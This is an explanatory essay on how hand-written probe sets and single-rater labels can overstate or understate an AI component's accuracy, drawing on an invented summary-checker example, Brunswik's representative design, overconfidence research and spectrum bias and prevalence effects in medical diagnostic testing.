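# Hand-written test sets and single-rater labels: what they can show about an AI component

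## Components, hand-written probe sets and the two doubts about them

Most AI products contain more than one model. A chat product may have a router that picks which model answers a request and a checker that reads the draft answer before the user sees it. Each is a component, meaning a part of an AI system with its own input and output that a developer can test separately. Developers usually test a component first with a probe set, a small collection of test cases, often a few dozen, written to measure that component. (This is unrelated to the other meaning of "probe" in AI research, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations.) The person who built the component frequently writes the cases and decides the right answer to each. The score may be the only evidence anyone has that the component works.

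The following example is invented, numbers included. A company has a tool that summarises documents, and one of its developers builds a checker for it. The checker takes a source document and one sentence of a summary, and flags the sentence if the document does not support it. To measure the checker, the developer writes 60 items, each a short source passage with a sentence about it. One passage reports that a museum opened in 1974 after two years of building work. "The museum opened in 1974" is a supported sentence. "The museum opened in 1974, a year late" is an unsupported one. Half of the 60 sentences are supported and half are not, and the checker does well on both halves:

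| Developer's label | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Supported | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 29 | 31 | 60 |

### The basic measures

The developer's verdict on an item is its reference label, the answer against which the checker's output counts as right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two agree: (28 + 29) / 60, or 95%. On its own that figure can hide a great deal. A checker that never flagged anything would get only 50% on this probe set, but on a set with 3 unsupported sentences among 60 it would get 57 right, the same 95%, and catch nothing. So evaluators usually split the figure up:

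- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unsupported sentences that the checker flags: 28/30, or 93.3%.
- Specificity is the share of supported sentences that it passes: 29/30, or 96.7%.
- Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are unsupported, going by the labels: 28/29, or 96.6%.

Sensitivity and specificity each use one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the ratio of supported to unsupported sentences even when the checker behaves the same.

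Many checkers compute a number, say from 0 to 1, for how doubtful a sentence looks, and flag every sentence above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates these numbers without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence gets a higher number than a randomly chosen supported one. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) writes it as an average over all such pairs, where a pair counts 1 if the unsupported sentence has the higher number, ½ if the two numbers tie and 0 if the supported sentence has the higher number.

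The invented probe set has 30 × 30 = 900 pairs, and the order of 814 of them can be worked out from the table. In 28 × 29 = 812 pairs, the unsupported sentence landed above the threshold and the supported one did not, so the order is right. In 2 × 1 = 2 pairs, the order is reversed. In the remaining 86 pairs, both sentences are on the same side of the threshold, and their order depends on the underlying numbers. The AUROC therefore lies between 812/900 and 898/900, or between 0.90 and just under 1. A perfect AUROC would mean that some threshold separates the two groups completely, but the developer might not have picked that threshold.

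### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic material

All of these figures describe 60 sentences that no summariser produced. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, offer useful terms for describing such test sets. They surveyed benchmarks for hallucination detectors, which look for fluent statements that the evidence does not support, and sorted the benchmarks by how the errors got into them.

Natural material is text that models produced while doing the intended task, with the errors found afterwards. Semi-natural material also contains genuine model errors, but somebody arranged or selected the conditions to make errors more likely. PsiloQA, for example, was built by giving models questions without the text needed to answer them, and HaluEval-Wild consists of real user queries selected as likely to trigger failures. In synthetic material, somebody creates the errors or the misleading evidence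 on purpose. FAVA-Bench contains text with false facts inserted, and FaithEval uses source passages constructed to contradict themselves or to lack the answer to the question.

For the summary checker, natural material would be sentences from summaries that the company's tool wrote for its customers. This is natural output, text that a model produced in its ordinary task and that nobody wrote or altered to serve as a test case. The developer could get semi-natural material by giving the tool documents with missing pages and asking about details on those pages. All 60 hand-written items, both supported and unsupported sentences, are synthetic. They are constructed items, cases that somebody wrote, edited or generated for testing.

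If the developer takes a sentence from a real summary and changes the date, the result is still a constructed item, because the developer thought of the error. In a mixed set, if the supported sentences come straight from the summariser and the developer writes the unsupported ones, a checker can score well by telling the two writing styles apart. The same distinction between natural and constructed items applies to components that read requests. A router's natural items are requests from real users who wanted the answer, while a developer's imitation of such a request is constructed, however realistic it sounds.

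Each of the three kinds of material has a drawback. Natural material is closest to deployment, but Belikova and Rykov point out that its error rates and forms are hard to control and vary between models. Semi-natural material over-represents the failures that its arranged conditions provoke. Synthetic material allows "targeted coverage and class balancing", but a detector may be responding to traces of how somebody made the errors, so a good result may not carry over to failures that occur naturally. They conclude that a score characterises "the detector-benchmark pair", since it is an average over that benchmark's cases. On this view, the 95% reflects both the checker and the 60 items, and the table doesn't show how much is due to each.

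### Why developers write their own cases

Writing test cases by hand is still often sensible, and sometimes the only option, because natural failures can be very rare. If the company's summariser produced one unsupported sentence in fifty, the developer would have to read and label about 1,500 sentences to collect 30 unsupported ones.

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, had this problem with a checker for AI memory systems, which store short notes drawn from conversations and documents. The checker looks mainly for notes that turn hearsay or a hedged remark into plain fact. To test it on natural output, Kwon had a model extract notes from the Enron company's emails and labelled 101 of the 1,415 candidates. Twenty-nine were bad, but only two were failures of the kind the checker targets. The other 27 were bad in other ways, such as describing a working relationship that the model had made up. Kwon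 reported no recall on the two targeted failures, because any ratio over two cases would be "a number without a measurement behind it". At that rate, finding thirty would take about 1,500 labels, more than the whole pool, even though the sample already favoured notes that the checker had flagged.

A developer can also use the component itself to find positives. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) does this with a classifier that assigns passages of online platforms' terms and conditions to 14 categories from a European Union transparency database. Fewer than 4% of the passage-and-category combinations were positive, so a random draw of 75 passages would have held about 42 positives at most, or three per category. The evaluation instead used 60 passages to which the classifier had assigned at least one category and 15 to which it had assigned none. This sample has enough positives to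 estimate precision but provides very little evidence of what the classifier missed, and the paper warns that its figures describe the sample and not the corpus. A developer who writes the cases by hand avoids the shortage of positives and can produce thirty in an afternoon.

In other cases the natural material exists but outsiders cannot get it. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of routing requests and relies mainly on public benchmarks, because realistic routing logs are "confidential and generally unavailable". It tests ambiguous requests by mixing mathematics and code in controlled proportions, and acknowledges that this does not cover the vague, conversational or history-dependent requests that a deployed router meets. Medicine has the same difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests whole language models rather than one component,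 has 142 items on Australian clinical policy. One practising general practitioner wrote them from public rules, and none comes from a patient record. A component that has not launched yet has no logs at all.

Hand-written items also give the developer control. When two items differ only in the words "a year late", and the checker flags one and passes the other, the developer knows those words made the difference. Two sentences taken from real summaries will differ in many ways at once. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) describes choosing control over realism. The researchers first had two commercial models independently label items built on real statutes and internal company policies. The models agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.47 on one pool of items and 0.40 on another, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then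 generated policies by rule, so that the right answer followed from the construction. This gave them "a label we can defend without appealing to anyone's judgement", and pairs of items with a single known difference. They acknowledge that it did not give them "ecological validity", because a model could be good at constructed policies and bad at a real company's documents.

### One doubt about the items, another about the labels

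One doubt concerns where the items came from. An error that somebody wrote to test a checker may be easier to catch than one that slipped into a summary unnoticed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, uses research papers into which a language model has inserted contradictions. The paper grants that the insertions may have odd wording or structure that makes them "easier to recognize than genuine errors". Human raters judged 50 of the contradictions for naturalness, and gave lower ratings for how well the text flowed around the insertion. The paper argues that this flaw should make the benchmark easier, so the AI reviewers' poor results are all the more worrying. That argument is sound, but only for poor results. The summary checker scored 95%, and the possibility that its items were easy is a reason to trust that score less.

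The doubt about where the labels came from would remain even if every item were real. Suppose one of the 60 sentences reads "The museum took two years to build". The passage mentions two years of building work before the opening, so the developer marks the sentence as supported. A colleague might object that the builders could have been converting an old warehouse. If the checker passes the sentence, its answer counts as correct because it matches the developer's label, even if the developer misread the passage. With only 60 items, changing three labels could move the accuracy to anywhere from 90% to 100%, depending on which three.

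In single-rater labelling, only one person assigns reference labels, so there is no way to tell how many such cases the set contains. *A-SAW* (2026), which evaluates a workflow of AI agents for software architecture, notes that when one rater rates each document once, measurement error can't be separated from real differences between the documents, and kappa can't be computed without a second rating. The rater in that study was a language model, but the same reasoning applies to a person.

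Real items with doubtful labels are common in software research. In *An Empirical Study of Gemini 3 for Detecting Natural Language Test Smells*, Lucas, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to find flaws such as vagueness in the written instructions that human testers of the Ubuntu operating system follow. Ubuntu's volunteers wrote these instructions for actual use, so the material is not artificial. One author labelled 103 steps from 15 test cases, out of 2,618 steps in the collection. Against those labels, Gemini reached a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.91.

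One of the disagreements shows how such figures depend on the author's labels. A step tells the tester to open the network manager "after approximately 30 seconds". The author labelled it ambiguous and Gemini did not flag it, so Gemini lost a point. Yet the paper says that "approximately" may be perfectly good guidance depending on the context. In their discussion of limitations, Lucas and colleagues call manual annotation "inherently error-prone" and say that it may introduce subjectivity. They also give a margin of error of about ten percentage points for the sample, but that covers only sampling error, not mistakes in the labels.

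Both doubts apply to Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's test of their compliance agent. They tested whether it could tell texts that conform to Canadian and Quebec law from texts that do not, using 15 short statements by invented governments. A language model generated the statements, and the researchers labelled them. The agent got all 15 right. The researchers write that this supports the claim that the pipeline works, but is "not a measure of accuracy in realistic conditions". One reason they give is that most of the violations are blunt, such as a government announcing a total embargo on medicines, so a model may recognise them without consulting the law. Another is that no independent annotator was involved in the labelling.

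It helps to keep the two doubts separate because they call for different work. If the developer of the summary checker asks a colleague to label the 60 items independently, the second set of labels will probably draw attention to the museum sentence, but the items will be just as artificial as before. Running the checker on last month's real summaries would provide natural items, but if the developer labels the sentences alone, every label is still one person's opinion.

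## Accuracy depends on the population of inputs

A checker can have one accuracy on the developer's 60 sentences, another on summaries of news articles and another on summaries of contracts, and all three figures can be correct. An accuracy figure is meaningful only if it has a target population, the set of inputs it is supposed to describe. For the summary checker, the obvious choice is the sentences that the company's summariser writes for its customers. The developer cares how the checker performs on sentences about invented museums only as a guide to how it performs on the summariser's sentences.

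### What optimistic bias is

Optimistic bias is the expected amount by which a test score exceeds accuracy on the target population, where "expected" means averaged over many repetitions of the test. Suppose the developer finishes the checker, leaves it unchanged, and writes hundreds of new 60-item sets the same way as before. The bias is the checker's average score on those sets minus its accuracy on customers' sentences. If it averages 95% on the sets and gets 83% of customers' sentences right, the bias is 12 percentage points. A negative bias means the test is pessimistic.

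Optimistic bias is different from sampling error, which is chance variation from one test set to another. The checker might get 57 items right in one batch of 60 and 54 in the next. Sampling error can raise or lower the score, and it shrinks as the set grows. Optimistic bias remains, so 6,000 items written the same way would give a very precise estimate of accuracy on the wrong population.

Overfitting and contamination are separate problems from optimistic bias. A developer overfits a component by adjusting it to the test items, for instance by rewriting the checker's instructions until it handles the museum sentences correctly. Contamination means that test items, or near copies of them, were in a model's training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. Both raise the score on those particular items, so a new, unpublished test set from the same author would reveal them. The new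 set would still miss optimistic bias, because its items would differ from customers' sentences in the same ways as the old ones.

### Where the gap comes from

To see what produces the bias, sort the inputs into types. Each type then has four numbers:

- v is its share of the probe set.
- w is its share of the target population.
- p is the component's accuracy on written items of that type.
- a is its accuracy on natural items of that type.

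The expected probe score is Σvp, the sum over all types of share times accuracy. Natural accuracy is Σwa. Adding and subtracting Σva splits the difference between them into two parts:

Σvp − Σwa = Σ(v − w)a + Σv(p − a)

The case-mix term, Σ(v − w)a, is positive when the author has written too many items of the types that the component handles well. The within-type term, Σv(p − a), is positive when written items tend to be easier than natural items of the same type.

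Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the summary checker receives three types of sentence. Some depend on one fact stated in one place, like the museum's opening date. Others combine facts from different parts of the document. The rest require judging whether the summary has changed the certainty or emphasis of the original, as when "may close" becomes "will close". Assume for now that written and natural sentences of the same type are equally hard, so that p = a and the within-type term is zero.

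| Type of sentence | Checker's accuracy | Share of probe set | Share of customers' sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact in one place | 0.98 | 80% | 20% |
| Facts from different places | 0.85 | 15% | 50% |
| Certainty or emphasis | 0.70 | 5% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | | 94.7% | 83.1% |

In a set of 60, the probe shares come to 48, 9 and 3 items. A checker with these accuracies would get about 57 right, which matches the developer's result. The same checker's accuracy is 11.6 percentage points lower on customers' sentences. The difference looks larger as an error rate, which rises from about one sentence in nineteen on the probe set to one in six on customers' sentences.

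The example so far assumes that written and natural sentences are equally hard. If the checker's accuracies on customers' sentences are instead 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and its accuracies on written items are unchanged, the probe score stays at 94.7% but natural accuracy falls to 77.0%. Of the 17.7-point gap, 14.0 points come from the case mix and 3.7 from differences within types. The developer could correct the case mix by rewriting the set with shares of 20%, 50% and 30%. The score would then be 83.1%, still 6.1 points too high. The remaining gap is larger than 3.7 points because the rewritten set has more items of the type where the checker's accuracy on written sentences most exceeds its accuracy on natural ones.

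How finely the developer sorts the cases changes the size of each of the two terms, but not the total gap. For example, the type "one fact in one place" covers both changed dates and changed job titles. If the developer wrote mostly changed dates, and real summaries mostly get job titles wrong, the mismatch counts as a within-type difference. If the developer splits the type in two, the same mismatch becomes a difference in case mix. A type that the developer never thought of has a share of zero in the probe set, so the checker could fail on every natural example of it without lowering its score on the probe set.

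### Brunswik and the sampling of situations

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues applied a "double standard" when they tested people. They worried about whether their participants were typical, but generalised freely from whatever situations they had set up in the laboratory. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) traces the history of his alternative, representative design, in which the experimenter draws situations from the environment to which the conclusions should apply, preferably at random.

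Brunswik tried this in 1944 in a study of how well people judge size. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine. At random moments, the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, then measured it. This produced 180 situations. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, notes that the experimenter chose a process for sampling tasks from the student's experience, rather than the tasks themselves. So although the study had a single participant, it could support valid conclusions about her ability. Brunswik conceded, in a passage that Hoffrage and Hertwig quote, that the sample might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'", but he thought it came closer than any laboratory design could.

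He warned experimenters against oversampling very improbable situations and against using situations that do not exist in the population at all. These faults correspond roughly to the two terms of the formula. An author who oversamples a rare type distorts the case mix, and one whose items have no natural counterpart measures p instead of a.

Representative design requires defining the population, which can be difficult. Brunswik acknowledged that his 1944 study never defined its population precisely. The developer of the summary checker would also have to choose one. If one customer summarises the same form a thousand times a day, a random sample of sentences will come largely from that form, but a random sample of customers will hardly include it. The two samples represent different populations, and the checker's accuracy may differ considerably between them.

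Collecting the sample has become easier since Brunswik's day. Hogarth contacted 34 students and executives on their mobile phones at random moments to ask about their decisions, and gathered about 1,200. Sampling is often even easier for a deployed component, because its logs already contain the situations.

Dhami and colleagues reviewed studies of how people judge both artificial and realistic cases, and found mixed evidence on whether the choice of cases changes the result. In one study, seven livestock experts seemed to rely on nine or more features when they rated 64 hypothetical pigs on paper, but on fewer than three when they rated pigs in photographs. In another, general practitioners weighted information much the same way in invented cases as in videotaped consultations. The review found the strongest evidence that the choice matters in research on confidence and hindsight bias.

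### Chosen quiz questions and random ones

In the standard confidence experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. If their average confidence is higher than the percentage they get right, they are overconfident. By 1991 psychologists had found overconfidence in many studies and widely regarded it as a flaw in human judgment.

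Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions was skewing the results. As far as they could tell, nobody in this field had defined a population of questions and drawn a random sample from it. Researchers used questions picked to be fairly difficult and sometimes misleading. For example, "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" makes a good quiz question because almost everyone gets it wrong (the answer is Rome), while easy pairs such as Berlin and Rome are left out.

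Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. For the city questions, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 people and used every possible pair.

| | Chosen questions | Random city pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
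| Correct answers | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 13.8 | −0.9 |

The same people looked badly overconfident on the chosen questions and almost perfectly calibrated on the random ones. Warning half of them about overconfidence beforehand made no difference, and offering a prize for the best performance didn't help. In a second experiment, 97 new students were overconfident by about 15 points on the chosen questions and by 2 to 4 points on the random ones.

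Their explanation is that people answer such questions with cues that usually work. Dhami and colleagues illustrate it with American cities. Someone who doesn't know two cities' populations may guess that the one with a very busy airport is larger. Among the 50 largest cities in the United States, that guess is right about 60% of the time when the cue applies. A person who uses it and reports 60% confidence is therefore well calibrated on random pairs. But Baltimore had more people than Atlanta, even though Atlanta had one of the world's busiest airports. Just by changing the mix of cases, a test author can push the person's score towards zero by collecting pairs like that one, or towards 100% by avoiding them.

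The same thing can happen with software. Suppose the summary checker works mainly by comparing the names and numbers in a sentence with those in the source. This method is excellent at catching changed dates but can't detect "may close" becoming "will close". If the developer thinks of changed dates when writing the probe set, it will consist largely of cases where the method works.

Some researchers disputed that the choice of questions explained overconfidence. One objection was that city populations and general knowledge are different subjects. Gigerenzer and colleagues responded by selecting 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and overconfidence reappeared. Griffin and Tversky (1992) replied that difficulty alone could explain this result, since people tend to be overconfident on any hard set. Brenner, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky (1996) also argued that overconfidence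 is not a selection effect and that random sampling does not eliminate it.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested these explanations on the accumulated data. The data included a 1994 study by Juslin that had also found almost no overconfidence on representative questions. They compared 95 sets of results from chosen questions with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people got 64% of the chosen questions right and 72% of the random ones. To control for difficulty, they then compared only hard sets on which people had got 65% right in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 percentage points on the chosen questions and 5 on the random ones.

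So selection seems to matter beyond its effect on difficulty, although the studies differed in other ways and people were still somewhat overconfident on hard, randomly sampled questions. Juslin and colleagues attribute much of this remaining overconfidence to statistical artefacts, such as random error at the ends of the confidence scale. The dispute over why people are overconfident matters less for test sets, because both sides accept that people got fewer of the chosen questions right. Griffin and Tversky's objection depends on that difference.

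The 1991 experiment also showed that people can learn what kind of test to expect. After every 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. On the chosen questions their average estimate was about one too low, even though their confidence in individual answers had been far too high. On the random city pairs it was about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues think that the students judged each block by their experience of other quizzes, which tend to be tricky. Someone who reads a lot of test scores can make the same kind of adjustment, and it will be similarly wrong when a set was put together differently from usual.

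### The argument that hand-written tests are too easy

The case for expecting hand-written probe sets to be optimistic can be written as three premises:

1. Authors write the cases that come to mind.
2. The component gets more of those cases right than of the cases it receives in use.
3. Nothing else about the test set makes up for the difference.

If all three are true, the expected score must exceed natural accuracy. They are not equally secure.

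There is good evidence that the cases people think of are a poor sample of the cases that occur. The quiz writers' choices are one example. Kwon's test of a checker for AI memory notes is another, since nearly all the bad notes in real output were of kinds the checker did not target. A developer who wrote test cases from the checker's specification would have left those kinds out. The premise applies less to a test writer who works from customer complaints or someone else's list of failure types, because that writer relies less on imagination.

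Whether a case that comes to mind is easy for the component depends on why the author thought of it. Such cases can be hard, as in the quiz research, where New York and Rome come to a quiz writer's mind because the answer is surprising. A developer who wants to show what the checker is for will probably think of plain examples, somewhat like the blunt violations in Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault's test of their compliance agent. But a developer who has just spent a week on a baffling failure will think of that failure.

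The premise that nothing makes up for the difference is the easiest to overlook, because it concerns the natural inputs as much as the written ones. Real traffic can consist mostly of trivial cases. Perhaps 90% of customers' sentences depend on one fact in one place, 8% combine facts from different places and 2% involve certainty or emphasis. With the accuracies in the first worked example, the checker would then get 96.4% of them right, and the developer's 94.7% would be slightly too low. A hand-written set can easily have too few trivial cases, because writing fifty nearly identical sentences that plainly repeat the source is tedious.

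### Tests written to break the system

The most serious objection to the argument is that many people write tests to make a system fail. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a wine expert who gives a friend bottles from his cellar on condition that the friend guesses where the grapes grew. Sometimes he picks a very atypical wine to test the friend's limits. The friend's success rate will then be lower than it would be on a representative selection, so it is not a good measure of how well he knows wine.

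An author with the same attitude might give the summary checker 10% one-fact sentences, 30% that combine facts and 60% that depend on certainty or emphasis. With the original accuracies, the score would be 77.3%, which is 5.8 points below the checker's accuracy on customers' sentences. The author could even keep only the items that the checker gets wrong, and the score would then be zero however good the checker was.

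Such tests can still be valuable. Twenty sentences that fool the checker prove that it has a weakness, but they don't show how often customers will run into it. Chase, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Visions of rationality*, make a similar point using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The illusion is robust, but vision scientists do not conclude from it that people are generally poor at judging length.

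Deliberately writing hard cases doesn't guarantee a pessimistic score, though, because people's idea of what is hard may not match the component's weaknesses. A passage full of legal vocabulary looks difficult, but the checker may handle it easily if the numbers in it are easy to compare. A hard type of case can also be easier when someone constructs it for a test than when it occurs naturally, which may be true of the contradictions inserted into papers to test AI peer reviewers.

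When that happens, the two terms of the formula have opposite signs. For example, suppose the checker's accuracies on customers' sentences are the lower ones, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. For the set written to break the checker, the case-mix term is −7.5 points because the set has so many hard items, and the within-type term is +7.8 points because each written item is easier than its natural counterpart. The score of 77.3% is close to the natural accuracy of 77.0% only because these two large errors happen to nearly cancel.

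The within-type term can also be negative, because hand-written passages can be too hard. An author may pack several traps into two lines in a way that no real document would, and a component that handles ordinary text well may fail on them. Such passages are examples of Brunswik's situations that don't exist in the population.

How the developer chose the items is therefore the best available clue to the direction of the bias. If the developer wrote the 60 sentences to illustrate what the checker should catch and what it should pass, 95% is more likely to be too high than too low. If the developer went looking for failures, it is more likely to be too low, unless the items are easy in a way the developer didn't notice. The size of the gap depends on w and a, which the developer can learn only from customers' sentences.

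## Clear cases and balanced classes

The developer of the summary checker wrote a test set of thirty plainly unsupported sentences and thirty plainly supported ones. In customers' summaries, some sentences are borderline and very few are unsupported. Borderline sentences lower the checker's sensitivity and specificity because they are harder to judge. Having so few unsupported sentences lowers its precision, because almost every sentence it reads is supported and could be wrongly flagged.

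Medical researchers have studied both problems in tests for disease for decades. They call the effect of doubtful cases spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect, and the share of people who have the disease its prevalence. For the checker, prevalence is the share of sentences that are unsupported. It is 50% in the probe set, and this section assumes that it is 2% in customers' summaries.

### Plain cases and borderline ones

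In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that clinical studies can misrepresent a test if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, the term "spectrum bias" arose from the 1978 paper's discussion of a patient spectrum, although the paper did not use the term.

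A cancer test of that period shows how much the range of patients can affect a test's measured sensitivity. Carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA, is a substance that many bowel tumours release into the blood. Gold and colleagues, who first isolated it, found it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, a sensitivity of 97%. *Characteristics of adenocarcinomas of the colorectum* (Jubert, Talbott and Maycroft, 1978) reports that only 58% of 97 patients with the same disease had a raised level before surgery. The patients without a raised level were more likely to have early-stage tumours. A study that included few early tumours would therefore have overstated the share of cancers the test detects.

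Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with diseases that have a numerical cut-off. Suppose diabetes is defined as a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre, and the laboratory measures glucose with some error. A person whose true value is 12 will almost certainly test above the cut-off, but a person at 7.1 could easily test above or below it. The test's error rate therefore depends on how many people have true values close to the cut-off.

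They simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, people's true values formed a single bell curve, so many were near the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the values formed two separate humps with few people in between, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. Prevalence was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. A researcher might get two humps by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy people from the surrounding community. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test that researchers try out at an antenatal clinic. The women there are mostly either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives who are very likely not to be, and hardly anyone is in the first few weeks of pregnancy.

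How well a document supports a sentence is also a matter of degree. If the document reports that "about 200 people" came to an opening, "200 people came" is a borderline case, and "2,000 people came" is clearly unsupported. A developer who sets out to write an unsupported sentence will usually write one like the second, because a test item needs a right answer and the first would be hard to label. So even a developer who isn't trying to make the checker look good has a reason to avoid borderline cases.

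In medical terms, the developer has run a case-control study, in which researchers recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that because such studies don't begin with people whose status is unknown, they tend to select people whose status is clearer than it would be in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the usual result as "the sickest of the sick" against the "healthiest of the healthy". Very sick patients inflate sensitivity, and very healthy controls inflate specificity.

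The radiology article extends the warning to AI systems that read medical images. A case-control test of such a system tends to leave out patients with another condition that looks like the disease. For the summary checker, the equivalent cases are supported sentences that heavily paraphrase the document or require a small inference from it. A developer who writes supported sentences by lightly rewording the source will produce hardly any of these, so the specificity of 96.7% is weak evidence of how the checker handles them.

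### How much the choice of patients changes the result

To measure such effects, researchers have compared studies of the same test that used different designs. They used the diagnostic odds ratio because it works for very different tests. It is calculated from the same two-by-two table as sensitivity and specificity, by dividing the product of the two counts of correct results by the product of the two counts of wrong ones. For the developer's table that is (28 × 29) / (2 × 1), or 406. A useless test has a ratio of 1. Prevalence cancels out, since doubling the number of supported sentences would double one count of correct results and one count of wrong ones.

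The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with some design feature divided by the ratio in studies without it. A value of 2 means that the diagnostic odds ratio is twice as high in studies with the feature, so the test appears more accurate in them.

Lijmer and colleagues (1999) applied the method to 218 test evaluations from 184 studies that earlier meta-analyses had collected. Diagnostic odds ratios were 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared patients with a separate control group as in studies that used an ordinary clinical population.

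Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. They also separated the most extreme case-control studies, which compared severe cases with healthy controls, from other case-control studies.

| Design feature | Analysis | Relative diagnostic odds ratio | 95% interval |
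|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control group | Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 | 2.0–4.5 |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | Rutjes and colleagues | 4.9 | 0.6–37.3 |
| Other case-control designs | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.4–3.4 |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | Rutjes and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.0–2.1 |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | Rutjes and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |

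The figure of 4.9 is the largest in the table and the least certain. It rests on five studies from two meta-analyses, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The two meta-analyses also differed, with a severe overestimate for a laboratory test for one kind of bacterial infection and a much smaller one for a questionnaire that detects alcohol problems. Rutjes and colleagues used a statistical model that lets an effect differ between medical problems. They consider it more appropriate than the earlier model, and it produces wider intervals, so the 1999 interval of 2.0 to 4.5 is probably too narrow.

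These overestimates look smaller in percentage points. The median test in the 2006 analysis had a diagnostic odds ratio of 30. If its sensitivity and specificity were equal, both would be 84.6%. Multiplying the ratio by 3.0 raises them to 90.5%, and multiplying it by 4.9 raises them to 92.4%. The 6-point overestimate hides nearly two fifths of the test's errors, and the 8-point overestimate hides about half.

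The 0.5 in the last row shows that selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that doctors order the test only for doubtful cases, because they treat obvious disease without it and don't test patients who are unlikely to be ill. A developer who tests the checker only on sentences customers have disputed would get a similarly pessimistic result.

Later evidence supports the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* found consistent evidence that case-control designs change the results. It also found that the sources of bias it examined generally affect sensitivity more than specificity. There are exceptions. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies of a genetic test, four of which had included people not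 suspected of having the disease. Leaving out those four did not materially change the test's overall performance, although sensitivity in the remaining five ranged from 59% to 92%. A test that detects a bacterium's genes may be no more likely to give a correct negative for a healthy person than for someone with another back complaint, in which case including plain negatives would make little difference.

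All of this evidence is observational, so studies with healthy controls may have differed in other ways from studies without them. The medical ratios also can't be used to correct an AI component's score, because its borderline cases may be more or less common than a disease's. They are evidence that choosing clear cases can matter a good deal, and that the effect varies from one test to another.

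### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

For prevalence, the size of the effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose the summary checker keeps its sensitivity of 28/30 and its specificity of 29/30 on customers' summaries, so that there is no spectrum effect at all. In 3,000 sentences with a prevalence of 2%, the expected results are:

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
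| Unsupported | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Supported | 98 | 2,842 | 2,940 |
| Total | 154 | 2,846 | 3,000 |

Of the 154 flagged sentences, 56 are unsupported, so precision is 36%, compared with 97% on the probe set. The only change is that there are now 49 supported sentences for every unsupported one.

The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed. Write π for prevalence, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. A share πs of all sentences are unsupported and flagged, and a share (1 − π)(1 − c) are supported and flagged anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

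precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of correct flags for each false one:

odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × s/(1 − c)

The last factor, s/(1 − c), is the positive likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely the checker is to flag an unsupported sentence than a supported one, and for this checker it is 28. On the probe set, π/(1 − π) is 1, so there are 28 correct flags for each false one. At a prevalence of 2%, π/(1 − π) is 1/49, and the odds that a flag is correct fall to 28/49, or four correct flags for every seven false ones. Precision would be 76% at a prevalence of 10% and 12% at 0.5%.

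The same is true of tests for disease. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. When half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when 5% have it, 19% of positive results are correct.

This problem does not show up in the accuracy figure. In the table of 3,000 sentences, the checker is right 2,898 times, or 96.6%, slightly more often than the 95% on the probe set. The balanced set therefore slightly understates accuracy here but greatly overstates precision. A developer who reports only accuracy would not notice the problem until customers complained about false alarms.

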